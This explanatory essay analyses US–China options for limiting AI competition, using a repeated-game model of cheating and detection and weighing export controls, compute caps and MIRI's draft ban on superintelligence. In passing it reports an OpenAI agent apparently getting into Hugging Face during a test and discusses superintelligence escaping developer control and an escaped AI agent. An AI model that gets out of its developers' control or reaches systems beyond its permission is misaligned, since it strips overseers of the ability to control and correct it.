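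Beijing has good reason to discourage purchases of H200 chips, because an AI industry built on them would suffer if Washington revoked the export licences. A guaranteed minimum supply would address this risk, but few American politicians would offer China one.

China can retaliate too. It supplies much of the world's gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. Its Commerce Ministry complained that the November chip rules violated the leaders' understandings, yet on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of these minerals to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was being patient but that "we do have many options". Each side is therefore holding back measures that would hurt the other. But the two governments disagree about what they promised in the trade truce, just as the United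 States and Japan disagreed about what Japan had promised in its 1986 side letter on semiconductors.

### When would cheating not be worth it?

No court could make the United States or China keep a mutual limit, so each would comply only as long as compliance served it better than cheating. Game theorists study this as a repeated game, in which two players face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

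Suppose each country decides every year whether to keep the limit. If both keep it, each gets a benefit R. A country that cheats while the other complies gets T, which is more than R. If both abandon the limit, each gets P, which is less than R. A benefit next year is worth d times the same benefit this year, where d is between 0 and 1. Each year, a cheat is caught with probability p, and both countries then abandon the limit for good.

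By cheating for a year, a country gains T − R. If it is caught, it loses R − P in every later year. Those losses are together worth (R − P)(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals (R − P) × d/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught, multiplied by this loss, is at least as large as the gain:

p × (R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Rearranged, restraint can hold if

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

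The condition is the same for a country that plans to cheat every year until someone notices.

Suppose a country's payoff is 5 in a year when it cheats and the other complies, 3 when both comply, and 1 in each year after the agreement breaks down. Cheating then gains it 2 once, and it loses 2 a year after the breakdown. If it values each year's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the future losses are worth 18, so the chance of detection must be at least 2/18, or 11 per cent, to deter cheating. At 60 per cent, the losses are worth only 3, and the chance of detection must be at least 67 per cent. Below 50 per cent, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

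Even a patient government can have a low d if it expects the agreement to collapse soon for some other reason. A government that values next year at 95 per cent of this year, and sees a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, has a d of about 0.9. If it puts that chance at one in three, because of Taiwan or an election, d drops to about 0.63. Better inspections could partly offset a lower d, but Russia's war in Ukraine ended inspections under New START.

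The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Inspectors never accuse an innocent country. With a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation each year, an agreement that ended at the first accusation would have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.
- Punishment is permanent. If both sides returned to the limit after three years, a false alarm would do less harm, but p would have to be 41 per cent instead of 11.
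- Both countries value everything equally, and the values never change.
- The country that was cheated can still respond.

Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee restraint. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will.

### Why a decisive lead could break the bargain

In the example, cheating brings a modest advantage, but AI might give the side that gets ahead a much larger one, such as the ability to disable its rival's weapons or automate its own research. The table shows how often inspectors would have to catch cheating as T rises, with R and P unchanged.

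| Gain from cheating, T | Chance of detection needed at d = 0.9 | At d = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 11% | 67% |
| 10 | 39% | Not enough even at 100% |
| 20 | 94% | Not enough even at 100% |
| 25 | Not enough even at 100% | Not enough even at 100% |

A decisive lead also removes the punishment for cheating. The formula assumes that a country caught cheating falls back to P, but a country that has already won need not fear the loser's response. Trump seems to see the competition this way, telling reporters after the Shenzhen meeting, "Whoever wins SI wins." If he is right, neither government could safely rely on the other's restraint in the final stage of the race, and if both knew when that stage would begin, they could abandon restraint well before then.

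The two countries also start from unequal positions. In September Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Suppose that Washington values an unrestricted race (P) at 3, because it expects to stay ahead, and an equal ceiling (R) at only 2. Washington would then lose nothing if the agreement broke down, and no amount of inspection would make the ceiling attractive.

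China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the United States to give up this advantage. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that he defined a fair relationship as one in which neither country seeks "unilateral absolute advantage". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denies that Washington wants to strangle China but insists on a "favorable balance of power". It would be hard to write a ceiling consistent with both positions.

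A danger that threatens both countries could still make the race less attractive to each of them. The Tsinghua commentary argues that incidents such as an OpenAI agent reportedly getting into Hugging Face during a test make sustained communication more important. If such incidents convinced both governments that an unrestricted race was worth −1 rather than 1, the chance of detection needed at d = 0.6 would fall from 67 per cent to 33 per cent.

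The November understanding needs much less checking than a ceiling would, at least in peacetime. An army that removes the human from its decisions gains a little speed, which is worth very little when it isn't fighting. If the gain is 0.2 and the loss from a breach is still 2 a year, because a breach would also damage the trade truce, p needs to be only about 1 per cent at d = 0.9. In a war, the extra speed could decide a battle and neither side would care much about trade talks, so the understanding is most likely to fail when it is most needed.

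### From technical talks to shared ceilings

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the US-China dialogue on AI to stay a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiating anything like an arms-control deal. The two sides would discuss cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. This has a good chance of working because neither side gives anything up and each benefits if the other's systems fail less often. It would also be easy to begin if both sides sent technical experts along with senior officials, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend after an unproductive meeting in Geneva in 2024.

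But such an exchange contains no limits, and it excludes what China complains about most. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the remote-access rule. Beijing could suspend the talks in protest at the next such rule. MacCarthy and Schonander are right to exclude chips at first, because putting them on the agenda would probably stall the talks even sooner.

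Bessent's idea of keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups could become a reciprocal limit. Each government would forbid its companies to offer models that help customers make biological weapons, and would tell the other about attempts. Neither would gain much by cheating, since terrorists could attack either country. Open-weight models, which many Chinese companies publish, make such a limit difficult. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, so an effective rule might have to block the release of some models. China would then give up more than the United States, and the two governments would have to discuss open-source policy, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

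Other proposals would limit computing power. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with extreme risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he suggests capping an AI system at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second once deployed. The deployment cap equals about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. A hospital's model might need eight, so ordinary uses would continue.

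Both sides could measure Aguirre's numerical caps, unlike terms such as "major" or "involved". But better software would let each country do more under the same cap every year, and inspectors might overlook a large system spread over many small sites. The caps would also restrict the leading country first. An unequal ceiling could address this. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 for their largest warships, which lasted until Japan left at the end of 1936. The United States might accept a similar ratio for military computing. Xi could hardly describe it at home as a relationship of equals, though China might prefer it to falling further behind.

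### The 2025 proposal to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Aaron Scher led the drafting. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone can show that it is safe to build.

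The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly twenty times as many. The 758 or so H100s allowed by the remote-access rule would reach the limit in about 39 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would also forbid research that could bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

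The draft is prohibitive, although it would let people keep using existing AI systems. Its training cap is low enough to stop both countries from building their next frontier models, and it doesn't guarantee a minimum that they may always build. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, although he also wants to prevent superintelligence from being built.

The case for the ban is that a superintelligent system might escape its developers' control. A looser ceiling would slow both countries' approach to that point but would not set a place to stop. Suppose a government values dominance at 20, a catastrophe at −100 and mutual restraint at 3. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, it expects 8 from building one, which is more than restraint offers, so it is tempted to cheat. At 15 per cent it expects only 2 and has no reason to cheat, even without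 monitoring. The prospects for a ban therefore depend heavily on what the two governments believe about the risk, and on whether each knows what the other believes.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a system a thousand times smarter than people, and called for a different path of development. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and went further, calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

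Supporters of a looser ceiling can object that a ban increases the reward for cheating. If everyone else has stopped, a secret project that gets slightly ahead may stay ahead for years. Inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centres, and watching researchers is much more intrusive and much less reliable. The coalition would also have to keep lowering the limit as methods improve. MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist yet.

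### The case against any limit

Trump told the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In September he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was ahead and meant to stay ahead. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous, blames them for AI-based attacks, and says America's best defence is for its own companies to remain at the frontier.

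This argument is reasonable against a ceiling that would stop American companies from building better defences, but weaker against a limit on use, since keeping a human in charge of an air strike doesn't slow a laboratory down. Bessent makes the same distinction. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

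A better objection is that the United States would be more likely than China to get caught breaking the agreement. American companies have employees who talk to journalists, and Congress can demand documents. China's government has much more control over its companies and newspapers. Suppose a violation had a 40 per cent chance of being discovered each year in the United States and a 5 per cent chance in China. With the original payoffs and d at 0.9, the United States would comply and China would not. Americans who distrust any deal with Beijing can accept the whole model and still reject a ceiling for this reason. They would have less reason to reject a rule against helping terrorists build weapons, because China gains little by breaking it.

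Chinese sceptics object that a fixed ceiling might preserve the American lead, and that inspections would show Washington how advanced China's chips are. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it will accept slower progress for a while to avoid depending on the United States. It may be equally unwilling to let the United States dictate how quickly it develops military AI.

Both governments would also need someone to administer the limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for talks with China. The Chinese government divides the work among at least as many ministries and agencies. If a Chinese official called to report an escaped AI agent, it is not clear who in Washington would have the authority to make any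 commitment in reply.
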